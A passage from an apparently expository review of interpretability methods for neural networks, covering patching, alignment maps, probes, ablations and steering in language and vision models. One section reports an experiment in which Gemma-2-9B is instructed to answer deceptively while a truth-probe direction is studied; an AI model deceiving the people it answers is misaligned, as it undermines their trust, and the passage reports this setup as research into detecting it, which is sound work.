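|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuit | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | Not run |
| Attribution patching of connections | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| The same with averaged slopes | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Similarity between one component's output and the next one's input | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.84 |

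Attribution patching with averaged slopes did best overall. The similarity method involves no intervention, so it is the benchmark's closest equivalent to functional connectivity. It usually beat a random circuit but did worse than one on this task in Llama. Exact patching did surprisingly badly in Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this is because they ran it on fewer examples, since it is slow, and because it measures connections one at a time, which may not predict the effect of changing many together.

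In the variable track, DAS did best overall, and sparse autoencoder features were no better than plain neurons. For example, when the variable was the position of the right answer in the multiple-choice task, DAS reached an average interchange accuracy of 78 per cent across layers in Llama, compared with 57 for selected neurons, 56 for selected autoencoder features and 49 for swapping the entire activation. The carry variable was harder. DAS and selected neurons both averaged 52 per cent in Llama, while in Gemma-2 2B selected neurons averaged 33 per cent and DAS 31.

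All the methods except the full swap learned from the same score that MIB reports, and DAS had the most freedom to fit it. The ranking therefore shows which method best finds a part of the activations that controls the output when set. It doesn't show whether the network uses that part when nobody intervenes, and interventions can give the wrong answer to that question in several ways.

### Activations outside the normal range

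A patch can combine values that never occur together. Suppose a network's natural activations fill a disc of radius r, centred at the origin. Copying the first coordinate of (r, 0) into (0, r) gives (r, r), which is √2 times r from the centre and so outside the disc. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that exhaustively patching single coordinates produces activations outside the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the axes. They also found that three common methods moved activations measurably away from their natural distribution: pushes along a difference of means, sparse autoencoder reconstructions, and a version of DAS.

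To show how this can mislead, they built a small network in which three units feed a score, and a positive score means class A. The third unit computes

max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The natural activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. The third downstream unit is zero for all four. Subtracting the class B average from the class A average gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this difference to the first class B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which sets the third downstream unit to 0.5 and the other two to zero. The network then outputs A, as the researcher hoped, but only through a unit that is zero for every natural class A activation.

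Such a patch can also have effects that a test misses. In an extended version of the network, the same patched activation leads to the expected answer in one context but to a third class in another, even though that second context would not produce the third class without the patch.

Moving the patched activation to the nearest point between the two natural A activations removes the effect. Grant and colleagues take this as confirmation that the departure from normal values caused the effect. But that point, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), is the average of the two A activations, and the network does not classify it as A either, so an activation can be close to natural ones without being realistic.

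Many claims still hold if the patched activation differs from natural ones along directions that later layers ignore. For other cases, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to DAS training. It penalises the distance between the patched activation and the average of natural activations that have the variable values the patch is meant to produce. In a seven-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought patched activations closer to natural ones without lowering interchange accuracy. On synthetic data, training on a modified penalty alone cut their measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007 at about the same accuracy, and the resulting directions generalised better to classes outside the training data.

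They caution that a smaller departure may still switch on a silent unit, and they have no general way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones. The penalty's target is also an average, so it can have the same flaw as the midpoint in the small network. A more direct check is to list which units become active only after the patch.

### Later layers that compensate

An ablation can fail to change the output because something downstream makes up for it. In the network

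b = max(0, 1 − a)
y = a + b

a normal run has a = 1, b = 0 and y = 1. Setting a to zero raises b to 1, so y is still 1. The researcher might conclude that a contributes nothing, although it supplied the entire output before the ablation.

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) cite work by McGrath and others (2023) and by Rushing and Nanda (2024) suggesting that language models compensate for ablated components. This limits what one of their own experiments can show. They removed a two-dimensional part of Llama 3.1 8B's activations that could control the carry in addition when patched. Accuracy on addition problems fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. They call this strong evidence that the model does not need that part, but not proof, because later layers might have compensated.

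Path patching reveals a's direct contribution here. Holding b at its original value of 0 while ablating a lowers y from 1 to 0. Ablating likely substitutes together also helps, as the eye-movement studies suggested. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) selected the five attention heads (the parts of a transformer layer that move information between token positions) most important for a type of problem and ablated all 31 combinations of them. Sometimes a single head accounted for most of the damage, and sometimes the effect depended on the group, which ablating heads one at a time would have missed.

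### Patches that work through a dormant route

Swapping a subspace can produce the right answer even though the layer plays no part in the behaviour. Let z be +1 or −1, and suppose that it reaches the output by a route that bypasses the layer under study. That layer has two units:

h₁ = z
h₂ = 0
y = z + 2h₂

Nothing downstream uses h₁. The second unit could affect the output, but it is zero on every input. If a base input has z = −1 and a source input has z = 1, swapping the component along the direction d = (1, 1)/√2 with the DAS formula changes the base activation from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The output becomes −1 + 2 = 1, which fully recovers the source's answer. The patch has copied z from a unit with no influence on the output into a unit that is normally inactive.

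Sutter and colleagues recount that Makelov and others called such results interpretability illusions. Makelov's group argued that a patch is unfaithful to the model if it relies on directions that later layers ignore. Wu and others replied that this is not a fault in itself, since a real representation may lie partly along ignored directions. For example, if an earlier layer writes z to both units, the network stores z along (1, 1)/√2, even if the next layer reads only the second unit.

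The reply is sound, and the example suggests how to tell the cases apart. When the network stores z in both units, h₂ varies with z in ordinary runs, and copying the whole layer changes the output. In the dormant case, h₂ never varies, and copying the whole layer from the source gives (1, 0) and leaves the output at −1. Only the partial swap seems to work.

That check can fail when both directions are active in ordinary runs. The search method can then combine a direction that separates inputs by one property with an unrelated direction that steers the output. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. They trained alignment maps to make the subject's gender control whether Pythia-1B, a small language model, continues a sentence with a singular or plural verb, although English has no such rule. The interventions had a strong effect when the map was a rotation followed by a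 linear map on just two coordinates.

The extra linear map helps because it can read along one direction u and write along another, v, as long as u·v = 1:

ĥ = h_base + (u·(h_source − h_base))v

Suppose h₁ is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and h₂ is negative for a singular verb and positive for a plural one. Both subjects are singular, so "the man" gives (−1, −1) and "the woman" gives (1, −1). If a patch reads along u = (1, 1) and writes along v = (0, 1), patching from "the woman" to "the man" yields (−1, 1), which makes the verb plural. The reverse patch leaves the verb singular. A rotation has to read and write along the same direction, so at 45 degrees the first patch would give (0, 0), on the boundary between singular and plural.

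Sutter and colleagues found the same pattern for a more plausible variable, MIB's carry variable in Llama. Rotations had aligned poorly with it, while the slightly more flexible map did much better. To see why, they moved activations to many points in the two-dimensional space and recorded the answers. The direction that separated problems with and without a carry was perpendicular to the direction that added or subtracted 10. They could also use the carry information to change answers by amounts other than 10, which no carrying algorithm would do. For ordinary subject-verb number agreement, by contrast, the natural activations already lay in the matching output regions.

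These maps and the small effect of the ablation are good evidence that the network was not using the discovered feature to carry. The ablation result is slightly weaker evidence than it appears, because 98.8 per cent is below the 99.12 ± 0.13 that random two-dimensional ablations gave. Testing a deliberately absurd rule with the same method is a useful control, because if the method also succeeds there, its accuracy alone cannot establish the sensible rule.

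### Alignment maps that can fit almost any algorithm

The risk grows when the map can be nonlinear. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with no limit on the map and under fairly mild conditions, any algorithm for a task can count as an abstraction of any network that solves the task. The most important conditions are that different inputs produce different activations, that for each possible answer every layer has an activation that produces it, and that the network has enough units to match the algorithm's steps. A sufficiently complex map can then do the computation that the researcher wanted to find in the network. It can identify the input from its activation, work out the algorithm's answer, and choose an activation that makes the network give that answer.

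Their experiments show that training can find such maps. A small network had learned to classify whether two pairs of items matched, meaning that the items were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With linear maps, interchange accuracy for the intermediate equality judgements fell sharply in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network stored them. With nonlinear maps, it was close to perfect in every layer. The most complex map reached over 80 per cent even in networks with random weights.

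On indirect object identification, nonlinear maps reached 100 per cent interchange accuracy in untrained Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models never learned the task during training, and the largest began to learn it only around step 3,000. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's own accuracy more closely, although it was sometimes higher.

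A random network is therefore as useful a baseline for DAS as it is for a probe. Testing on new inputs is another check. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the nonlinear map's accuracy was low on the new names. This problem had not shown up on ordinary held-out data, because the same names appeared in both the training and test sets.

They recommend linear maps when there is reason to expect linear representations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers some practical support: it reports no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable nonlinearly, though some small recurrent networks do. But the parasite features show that using linear maps does not remove the problem.

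The trade-off also affects benchmark scores. In the shared task that extended MIB, a nonlinear variant of DAS raised Llama's average accuracy on the variable for a city's country from 58 to 70 per cent. A simpler variant with less capacity did equally well, which is somewhat reassuring. Arad and colleagues still ask for more controls, because the method may have learned the variable itself instead of finding it in the model.

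### A placebo direction in a chess model

An intervention can also have a real effect that is not specific to the variable being studied. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* tests this in a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays chess without searching through future moves. The variable is the absolute pin, where a piece cannot legally move because moving would expose its own king to attack.

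A linear probe identified pins much better than three baselines: the raw board, an untrained model and random labels. Patching along the difference between average activations with and without a pin changed the model's estimate of the position's value. By the standards of many studies, these results would be good evidence that the model represents pins and uses them.

The study then pushed the activations by the same amount along a placebo direction, which represented whether a king and a piece such as a rook or bishop were lined up on the board, with or without a pin. This direction was nearly at right angles to the pin direction, yet it had a larger effect. Comparing the pin direction only with random directions would not have revealed this, since most random directions have little influence on the output.

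The placebo can have an effect of its own, because alignment with the king can matter in chess without a pin. Its larger effect shows that a change in the value estimate is weak evidence for a mechanism specific to pins, though the pin direction may still be relevant. The result also depends on which output is measured. The recommended move rarely changed, even when the value estimate shifted into a different range. In both this model and a smaller one with 9 million parameters, the probe worked best at a different layer from the one where patching had the most effect, so probe accuracy would have been a poor guide to where to intervene.

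### Moving a computation into another prompt

If an attention head carries the instruction to add, inserting its activation while the model processes a subtraction prompt should make the model add. Quirke tested this in three language models with seven to eight billion parameters, using problems about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times. The full test covered about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and problem type.

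The heads had already passed the usual tests. For time problems in Qwen, ablating the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, which divides its probability by about 6.5. The largest drop on any other type of problem was 0.486. A simple linear classifier could read the type of problem from the selected heads. Restoring the leading head's original activation at the prompt's tokens repaired 82 per cent of the damage from ablating it, while restoring it at the answer's tokens repaired only 6 per cent. The head therefore seemed to affect the answer while the model was processing the question.

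Quirke then copied the head's activation from a time-addition prompt into a matching time-subtraction prompt. This raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.209, but an activation from a prompt for the same computation as the target raised it by 1.338. The patch had brought over something general about the source prompt, and the scores of unrelated answers also rose, so the 1.209 increase does not show a partial transfer of addition.

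None of the eight heads or groups of heads that worked on the prompt side passed the transfer test. Their effects were close to zero, in the wrong direction, or no larger than those of the controls. Quirke also tried a direction in Qwen's residual stream that separated addition from subtraction inside longer problems such as (a ± b) × c. The model gave the other operation's answer in 0 of 32 attempts each way, which puts the true rate below about 11 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. But one way, the intervention barely changed the output, so that result is weaker evidence.

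A failed transfer is weak evidence if the method could not have detected a successful one, so Quirke tried the method on states known to work. Adding a task direction to an incomplete prompt in Qwen raised success on a comparison task from 27 to 80 per cent, but the same direction never overrode an explicit instruction to do the opposite. In a tiny transformer trained on addition and subtraction, one of three training runs produced a compact internal state for the operation. In that run, the intervention switched the operation in 94 per cent of cases, compared with 33 per cent for the strongest control.

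The main test required an attention head to override an explicit instruction in a large model, and neither success met that requirement. The results are evidence against these particular heads carrying a portable "add" or "subtract" command. Several heads acting together, or another part of the network, could still carry one.

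## Experiments that decode a variable and also intervene on it

The attention heads in Quirke's study passed a decoding test and an ablation test but then failed the transfer test. Other researchers have also applied a probe and an intervention to the same variable in the same model. The probe and intervention results disagree more often than they agree, though some of the disagreement comes from how the interventions were designed.

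### Erasing the information a probe found

The idea of combining decoding with intervention goes back to amnesic probing, which Elazar and others published in 2021. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026), Elazar's group removed the information that a probe had identified, measured how the model's behaviour changed, and found that a probe's accuracy need not correlate with the importance of the information for the task.

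Removing a probe's direction does not always remove the information. In the earlier two-unit example, h₁ = z + n and h₂ = n, and the probe's direction is (1, −1). Projecting it out replaces both units with their average:

(h₁ + h₂)/2 = z/2 + n

What is left after removing the probe's direction still has a correlation of 0.45 with z, so a model could go on using z and behave much as before. One remedy is iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a probe, projects out its direction, and repeats on what is left until new probes can no longer decode the variable. Here the second round removes the direction (1, 1) and leaves both units at zero. That erases n as well as z, so any damage might come from losing n.

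Tiwari and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Canby and others for two requirements that cover these cases. An erasure should be complete, removing all information about the target variable, and selective, preserving unrelated information. In the example, projecting out (1, 0), the direction in which the two class averages differ, meets both requirements because it removes everything except h₂ = n. In a real model, researchers can check completeness by training a new probe after the erasure. If that probe still succeeds, an unchanged output provides little evidence about whether the model uses the variable.

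### Information in a place where nothing uses it

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each as a token. An extra token, CLS, gathers information from the patches, and the model computes its answer from CLS alone. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, fine-tuned a 12-layer vision transformer to count between one and ten black shapes on a grid, and it reached 100 per cent accuracy on test images. They trained linear probes to predict the count from a single token. To intervene, they took an image with two objects, A and B, made a copy without B, and patched single objects or the CLS token from one image's run into the other's.

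| Token | Layers | Probe accuracy for the count | Effect of patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object A | Middle | Weak | Answer moves to the source image's count |
| Object A | Final | Above 90 per cent | None |
| CLS | Middle | Above 90 per cent | None |
| CLS | Final | Above 90 per cent | Answer moves to the source image's count |

The first row is surprising because object A is in both images. Copying A's activation from the two-object run into the one-object run adds no new object, yet the answer changes from 1 to 2. By the middle layers, A's token must therefore contain some information about the rest of the image.

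The second row follows largely from the architecture. An object token can affect the answer only if a later attention step carries its information to CLS. After the last such step, the object tokens can't affect the answer, however well a probe decodes them. The third row probably has a different cause. Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still writing new information into CLS at that stage, which would override the patched value.

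"Weak" in the table also depends on the probe's label, which was the exact total. The middle-layer tokens seem to contain something cruder. When the source image had three objects and the target only one of them, patching the shared object raised the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3. When the source had four, no patch restored the full count. A signal such as "there is another object" would explain part of this, and a probe trained on that label might do well. The label also matters in the early layers, where copying object B into the image that lacks it changes the answer from 1 to 2. At that depth B's token represents one shape, which contributes to the count, so a probe can decode little about the total from it.

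Huang and Chang tested a single checkpoint from one training run on 20 pairs of images. A useful control would be to patch in object A from a different one-object image, which would show how much the answer changes when the source has the same count.

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, chose a task for which they could write down the intermediate steps in advance. Their networks receive a number N, a base B and a digit position D, counted from the right starting at zero, and have to give that digit of N written in base B:

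y = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

For N = 100, B = 3 and D = 2, the network would divide 100 by 9, round 11.1 down to 11, and take the remainder after dividing by 3, which is 2. Darade and Thorat trained three 10-layer transformers from scratch. Their average accuracy on combinations of N and B not in the training data was 99.83 per cent.

At the token that holds D, linear probes predicted the intermediate steps B^D (R² of 1.00 at layer 0) and the quotient N / B^D (R² of 0.96 at layer 2). A regression on the raw values of N, B and D reached only 0.25 and 0.50, so these quantities were much easier to decode from the network's activations than from its inputs. Some of this came from the architecture, since untrained networks scored nearly as well in some cases. For the quotient, training closed at most a third of the gap between the untrained score and a perfect one.

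If the network follows the formula, the output positions should receive the quotient from D's position. Attention passes information between positions through vectors called keys and values. Darade and Thorat replaced the keys and values from D's position with those from a donor run, changing only what the output positions received. Since the quotient depends on all three inputs, the answer should change if any one of them differs in the donor run.

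| Input that differs in the donor | Original answer (%) | Donor's answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| N | 100 | – |
| B | 100 | – |
| D | 0 | 99.84 |

The output positions receive D through this route but nothing about N or B, although a probe at the same token decodes the quotient almost perfectly. The last row is also a positive control because it shows that the patch was strong enough to change the answer, which makes the null results in the first two rows convincing.

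Other interventions fit this account. Blocking the route in layers 4 to 9 left accuracy at 99.75 per cent, while blocking it in layers 0 and 1 lowered accuracy to 73 per cent. A search for a small sufficient set of attention routes kept about 20 per cent of the candidate connections, with which the network reached 93.4 per cent accuracy. In that set, N, B and D travelled mostly separately and came together only at the output positions. The network might still compute a quotient there, after the three inputs arrive. Darade and Thorat did not fully work out that last stage, so their result rules out one route for the quotient but does not establish which algorithm the network uses.

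### Removing the date from a question about dates

Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026), in *When and How Long?*, asked language models questions such as how many days lie between 15 March and 22 June. Their main model, Gemma 2 2B, answered 42 per cent correctly. They trained a probe on 3,650 other prompts, ten for each day of the year, to predict the date as a position on a circle, so that 31 December and 1 January are neighbours. The paper opens by reporting an R² of 0.996 at layer 20, but they ran the ablations at layer 1, the second of 26 layers, where the probe's R² was 0.98.

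Projecting out the probe's subspace lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. Projecting out a trained four-dimensional subspace at the same layer lowered it from 42 per cent to zero, while projecting out random four-dimensional subspaces lowered it by 0.04 points on average. The contrast also appeared in three other models with up to nine billion parameters, and in two small tests on other tasks. On 25 single-digit additions, for example, removing a trained subspace lowered accuracy from 100 to 32 per cent, and removing the probe's subspace made no difference.

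Fadnavis and colleagues also measured how far apart the two subspaces are, by pairing their closest directions and averaging the angles between them. For random subspaces with k dimensions inside a space of d dimensions, this average is about

arccos √(k/d)

With k = 4 and d = 2,304, the expected angle is 87.6 degrees, and the observed angle was 87.9. The paper concludes that the probe found a direction unrelated to the model's computation, and that this is a general failure of probes.

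How they trained the second subspace matters for that conclusion. They call the method DAS, but they trained the subspace by ablating it, not by swapping its contents between runs. The loss they print would reward keeping the right answer, which would select a subspace the model can do without. However, the supplement calls the procedure "ablation-maximising", and the reported training losses are negative, which a negative log-probability cannot be, so the training evidently maximised the damage. The collapse generalises to test questions that were not in the training set, but they had trained the subspace to cause it.

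Several of their measurements suggest that the ablation disrupts the model instead of just depriving it of the dates:

- It raised the negative log-probability of the right answer by 69, which means dividing its probability by about 10³⁰. A model that spread its probability evenly over Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens would have a value of only 12.5.
- In one test, none of the answers after the ablation began with a whole number. A model that had only lost the dates could still guess one.
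- The trained subspace accounted for 19 per cent of the activation's length, compared with 4 per cent for a random subspace, so the random controls removed much less.
- At layer 1, the sparse autoencoder features closest to the subspace respond to forms of "to be", such as the "is" just before the answer.

The damage is partly selective, though. The same ablation left accuracy at 100 per cent on 80 additions and 80 counting problems, but lowered it from 37.5 to 27.5 per cent on problems about removing items and from 17.5 to 8.5 per cent on date questions with a different wording. So date questions do depend on something in this subspace, but it could be the form of the question rather than the dates. The subspace would then play a permissive role, like the upstream area in the songbird experiments. To show that the subspace carries the dates, a researcher would copy in its contents from a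 question about other dates and check whether the answer changes to the number of days for those dates.

The null result for the probe's subspace has its own weakness, because projecting out a probe's direction can leave the variable decodable, as the two-unit example shows. The probe's subspace also held only 3 per cent of the activation, even less than a random one. INLP and another erasure method, LEACE, did no damage either, which supports the claim that the model does not need these directions. But projecting out the directions in which the average activations for different dates differ lowered the model's accuracy by 18.5 points, or nearly half, so it is hard to maintain that removing date information leaves the answers intact.

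Those damaging directions were 87.3 degrees from the trained subspace, almost as far as random ones, so the angle is a poor guide to influence here. The paper's formula relating angle to influence assumes that activations vary equally in every direction. In this layer, nearly all the variation lies along about 12 directions, so a small overlap with one of them can have a large effect.

Their evidence against relying on probe accuracy is stronger. In an untrained Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, a date probe already reached an R² of 0.956. Training raised this only to 0.998, while other signs of date processing developed.

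### Which parts of a truth direction matter

Tiwari and colleagues started from a probe whose direction influences the output of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They told the model to answer deceptively and asked it whether statements about topics such as cities, inventors and animals were true or false. At layer 20, the direction separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. Projecting it out flipped 18.1 per cent of the model's answers.

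To find which sparse autoencoder features account for this effect, they then ranked the 16,384 features in two ways. The first ranking used alignment with the probe, |w·d|, where w is the probe's direction and d is the feature's. The second used the model's sensitivity, the average absolute slope of the difference between the "True" and "False" scores as the feature's coefficient changes. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features, compared with 0.6 expected by chance.

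Ablating 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13 per cent of answers, and ablating 54 flipped 27 per cent. Ablating an equal number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 per cent, and ablating random features flipped 1 per cent. All the outputs were still "True" or "False". When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed: the shared features flipped 12.2 per cent and the probe-only features 8.5 per cent.

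In a further comparison, they removed 16 features at a time, chosen in different ways:

| How the 16 features were chosen | Answers flipped (%) | Relative change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Actual contribution to the probe's score | 17.6 | 0.40 |
| High on both lists | 12.1 | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1 | 0.16 |
| Highest sensitivity | 5.4 | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8 | 0.00 |

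The features with the highest sensitivity did no better than those most aligned with the probe, probably because both rankings ignore how active a feature is. Removing a feature changes the output by roughly its coefficient times its slope. For a feature with a slope of 2 and a coefficient of 0.1, that change is about 0.2, while for one with a slope of 0.5 and a coefficient of 3, it is about 1.5.

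For the top row, which takes the coefficients into account, Tiwari and colleagues trained a small filter to reproduce the probe's score from as few features as possible, without using the model's gradients. Removing those 16 features flipped almost as many answers as removing the whole direction. In this model, a probe was a good guide to influential features once the researchers examined what produced its score on real inputs. The shortcut of comparing directions alone failed, as Tiwari and colleagues themselves say.

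It is less clear that the features concern truth. Before any intervention, the model answered "True" to 710 of 800 statements, so its answers had little to do with the facts. Ablating 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and the share of correct answers fell from 40 to 33 per cent. Features that make the model more likely to say "True" in general would produce the same pattern. Testing them on true-or-false questions where the model answers "False" more often would help to separate the two possibilities. The effect peaked at 31 per cent with 96 shared features and fell to 10 per cent with 126, because the lower-ranked features pushed the answer the other way.

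### When steering along a decodable direction does nothing

In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) asked whether a probe's direction gains influence as a model learns. Xun used the Pythia models, whose developers published snapshots from throughout training, and fixed the analysis before collecting the data. The experiments covered six model sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight snapshots each, on four types of task. In every combination of size, snapshot and task, a probe predicted the label with an AUROC of at least 0.99 on the data used for the main analysis.

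Xun then added the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, to the activation and measured the change in the answer token's score relative to its strongest competitor. In 43 of the 48 combinations of size and snapshot, the effect was within two standard deviations of the average effect of random directions of the same length. Of the other five, four were negative, all within the first 2,000 training steps, and one was positive. About two of the 48 would fall outside that range by chance.

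An easily decoded label could explain part of this. At step 1,000 the probe was already near perfect, but the 12-billion-parameter model's own answer scores separated the labels with an AUROC of only 0.52. The model could not yet do the task, so the direction had little behaviour to influence. The label may have been decodable simply because the prompts differed in their wording. Probing an untrained network would test this, but the study's earliest snapshot is from step 1,000. The late snapshots are more informative because the same model's answer scores reached an AUROC of 0.91 by the end of training, and steering still had no detectable effect.

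The size of the push is a more serious problem. The largest effect in the study was 0.016, smaller than the typical effect of a random push in the two largest models (0.029 and 0.033). The push's size relative to the activations also differed at each snapshot. In the largest model, the usual size of the activation's component along the probe's direction grew from 0.04 at the first snapshot to 2.16 at the last, so a push of length 1 went from about 26 times the usual size to less than half of it.

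Xun anticipates the objection that the interventions were too weak and replies that the effect stayed flat over a range of strengths. This makes weakness a less likely explanation, but how much less likely depends on how far the range extended. Testing a direction known to steer the same models would settle whether the interventions were strong enough. Xun also argues that the probe's own direction is the most direct path for an intervention, which is true only if the later layers respond to it. Xun accepts that the result shows only that a good direction for decoding a variable need not be good for changing it, and that steering may still be possible.

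The data also do not support Xun's conclusion that later layers increasingly ignore the direction. Xun bases it on the effect of the push divided by the usual size of the component, a ratio that is never above 0.11 per cent at the end of training in the three largest models. But the push always had length 1, so growth in the component lowers the ratio. If a unit push changed the score by 0.002 throughout training while the component grew 57-fold, the ratio would shrink 57-fold even though the component's total contribution to the score would become 57 times larger.

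Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, obtained the opposite result for the language of a model's reply, using Qwen 3.5-2B and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. For each layer, Srivastav took activations from 20,000 pairs of translated sentences, found the 150 directions along which the activations varied most, and kept the one that best separated the two languages relative to the spread within each. Srivastav reports no probe accuracy for this direction but cites earlier work showing that linear probes can decode language.

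Srivastav measured each push in multiples of the average gap between the two languages along this direction. At layer 18 of Qwen, a push of five gaps turned replies to English prompts into text that was 99.4 per cent Chinese characters, compared with 2.7 per cent for a random push of the same length. The opposite push lowered the share of Chinese characters to 0.1 per cent, compared with 86.6 per cent for a random push. At layer 17, a push of three gaps was enough to produce 95 per cent Chinese with little repetition. Steering also worked between English and Spanish, so the direction does more than switch the script. In Llama's late layers, random pushes also changed the language to some extent, which made the control less clean.

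Removing the direction had a much smaller effect than pushing along it. In Qwen, ablation in the early and middle layers left replies to Chinese prompts at their usual 89 per cent Chinese characters. Ablation lowered the share only in the last layer, to 18 per cent, and the model then mostly switched to English. Srivastav suggests that the models also encode language in other directions. If so, pushing along the direction can change the language of the reply at a layer where removing it has no effect, and ablation alone would not have revealed the direction's influence there.

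The contrast with Pythia has several possible causes. First, Srivastav pushed by several times the natural gap, while Xun's main push was less than half the usual size of the component in the largest trained model. Second, Srivastav chose a direction by how far apart the languages lie along it, which is closer to a difference of means than to a probe's weights. Third, the choice of language affects nearly every word of a reply, so the model has to keep track of it. Steering the Pythia models along a difference of means, with pushes of several gaps, would separate the first two causes from the third. Shafran and Geva's causal probes, which used the same direction to detect concepts and to steer, suggest that the choice of direction explains part of the contrast.

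### Four combinations of decodability and influence

These experiments include every combination of the two properties. The last column gives an alternative explanation for each result or a limit on it.

| Decodable? | Influential? | Example | Study | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Truth direction in Gemma | Tiwari and colleagues | It may control a general tendency to answer "True" |
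| Yes | Yes | Language direction in Qwen and Llama | Srivastav | The pushes were several times the natural gap |
| Yes | No effect found | Quotient at the token holding D | Darade and Thorat | The output positions may compute their own quotient |
| Yes | No effect found | Object tokens in the final layers | Huang and Chang | Few or no attention steps remain to pass the count on |
| Yes | No effect found | Date probe's subspace in Gemma | Fadnavis and colleagues | The date may survive the ablation in other directions |
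| Yes | Rarely | Probe directions in Pythia | Xun | The push may be too small to detect an effect |
| Weakly | Yes | Object tokens in the middle layers | Huang and Chang | A probe for a cruder label might succeed |
| Weakly | No effect found | CLS token in the early layers | Huang and Chang | Later layers may overwrite the patch |

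## What changes when units can be set directly and runs replayed exactly

Researchers could resolve most of the doubts about these experiments just by running the same models again with a different probe, patch or other intervention. Neuroscientists seldom have that option, which is where the analogy between the two fields fails.

### How access to a brain and a network differs

The interpretability researcher Chris Olah listed the main advantages of studying artificial networks over brains in his note *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*. Neuroscientists can record only some neurons, with limited choice over which, and can present only so many stimuli. In an artificial network, it is not unusual to record every unit on millions of inputs.

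Researchers also know less about the wiring of a brain than about that of an artificial network. The human brain has trillions of synapses, and Jain and Lichtman (2026) describe neurons with thousands of partners, many of them far away. Mukherjee writes in *Interpretability Vs Neuroscience*, a summary of Olah's note, that even a complete map of these connections would leave their strengths unknown.

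| | Brain | Artificial network |
|---|---|---|
| Units recorded | Usually a few hundred neurons out of a vast number | All of them |
| Wiring | Nearly complete maps for a few small animals, mostly without connection strengths | Every connection and its weight |
| Setting a unit | Light or current pushes activity up or down, often in neighbouring cells too | Any unit, to any value, at a single token |
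| Noise between trials | The same stimulus produces varying responses | None on the same machine with the same settings, otherwise rounding differences |
| Feedback | Signals return to where they started | None within one pass of a transformer |
| Cost of a repeat | Laboratory time, and the animal may tire or change | One more run of the program |

Feedback can change the measured effect of a push on a unit. In the two-unit system with s = 2, a constant input of 1 raised the first unit by only 0.2, because the second unit responded and pushed it back down. Without the return connection, the first unit would have risen by 1. If a researcher raises a unit by 1 in a single pass of a transformer, it stays exactly 1 higher, and all the resulting changes are downstream of it. Generating text creates a loop, since each new token becomes input to the next pass, but this loop always runs through a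 token the researcher can read.

The time it takes to repeat a trial limits which experiments are practical. At the worm experiment's pace of one stimulation every 30 seconds, stimulating each of the 188 neurons in the head once would take 94 minutes. A researcher studying a language model can run hundreds of ablations in parallel.

### No hidden unit can be a common cause

Unrecorded neurons are the main obstacle to estimating influence from brain recordings. Artificial networks don't have this problem, because researchers can record every unit and also have the input. If two activations correlate, either one influences the other, a third recorded unit drives both, or the correlation comes from the input.

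The back-door criterion is a rule in causal inference for when recordings are enough to work out the influence of A on B. Roughly, the researcher has to record variables that block every route by which something else could affect both A and B. Mehler and Kording estimate that for many questions about the brain, these variables would include millions of neurons. For a unit in layer 10 of an artificial network, recording the activations it reads from layer 9 is enough.

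This does not make passive recordings sufficient. The unit's activation is an exact function of the activations it reads, so once the researcher holds those fixed, the unit can take only one value and there is nothing to compare. Mehler and Kording accept that complete recordings could reveal influence, but only if the neurons are noisy and the researcher knows how they respond to input. Noise supplies the comparison by making a neuron fire on one occasion and stay silent on another in otherwise identical circumstances. An ordinary artificial network lacks this noise, so in this respect its recordings are less informative than a complete recording of a brain would be. The copying network had the same problem, because unit a never differed from the label z.

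Researchers can supply the missing variation by setting the unit. They can also calculate the effect of a small change from the weights and activations by computing the Jacobian. With either method, they don't have to infer influence from correlations, and the objection about hidden neurons no longer applies.

The input can still produce correlations between units that do not influence each other. Suppose one unit responds to French text and another to text about food. On a collection of French recipes and English financial news, they are perfectly correlated. On a collection with equal numbers of recipes and financial news articles in each language, they are uncorrelated. The weights are the same in both cases, so the correlation depends on the texts as well as the network.

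### The same run with and without a change

If an experimenter stimulates a neuron and the animal turns left, the experimenter can't tell from that trial whether it would have turned left anyway. They can try again later without the stimulation, but by then the animal may be more tired or may have learned something. Nobody can observe the same case both with and without the treatment, which Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called the fundamental problem of causal inference.

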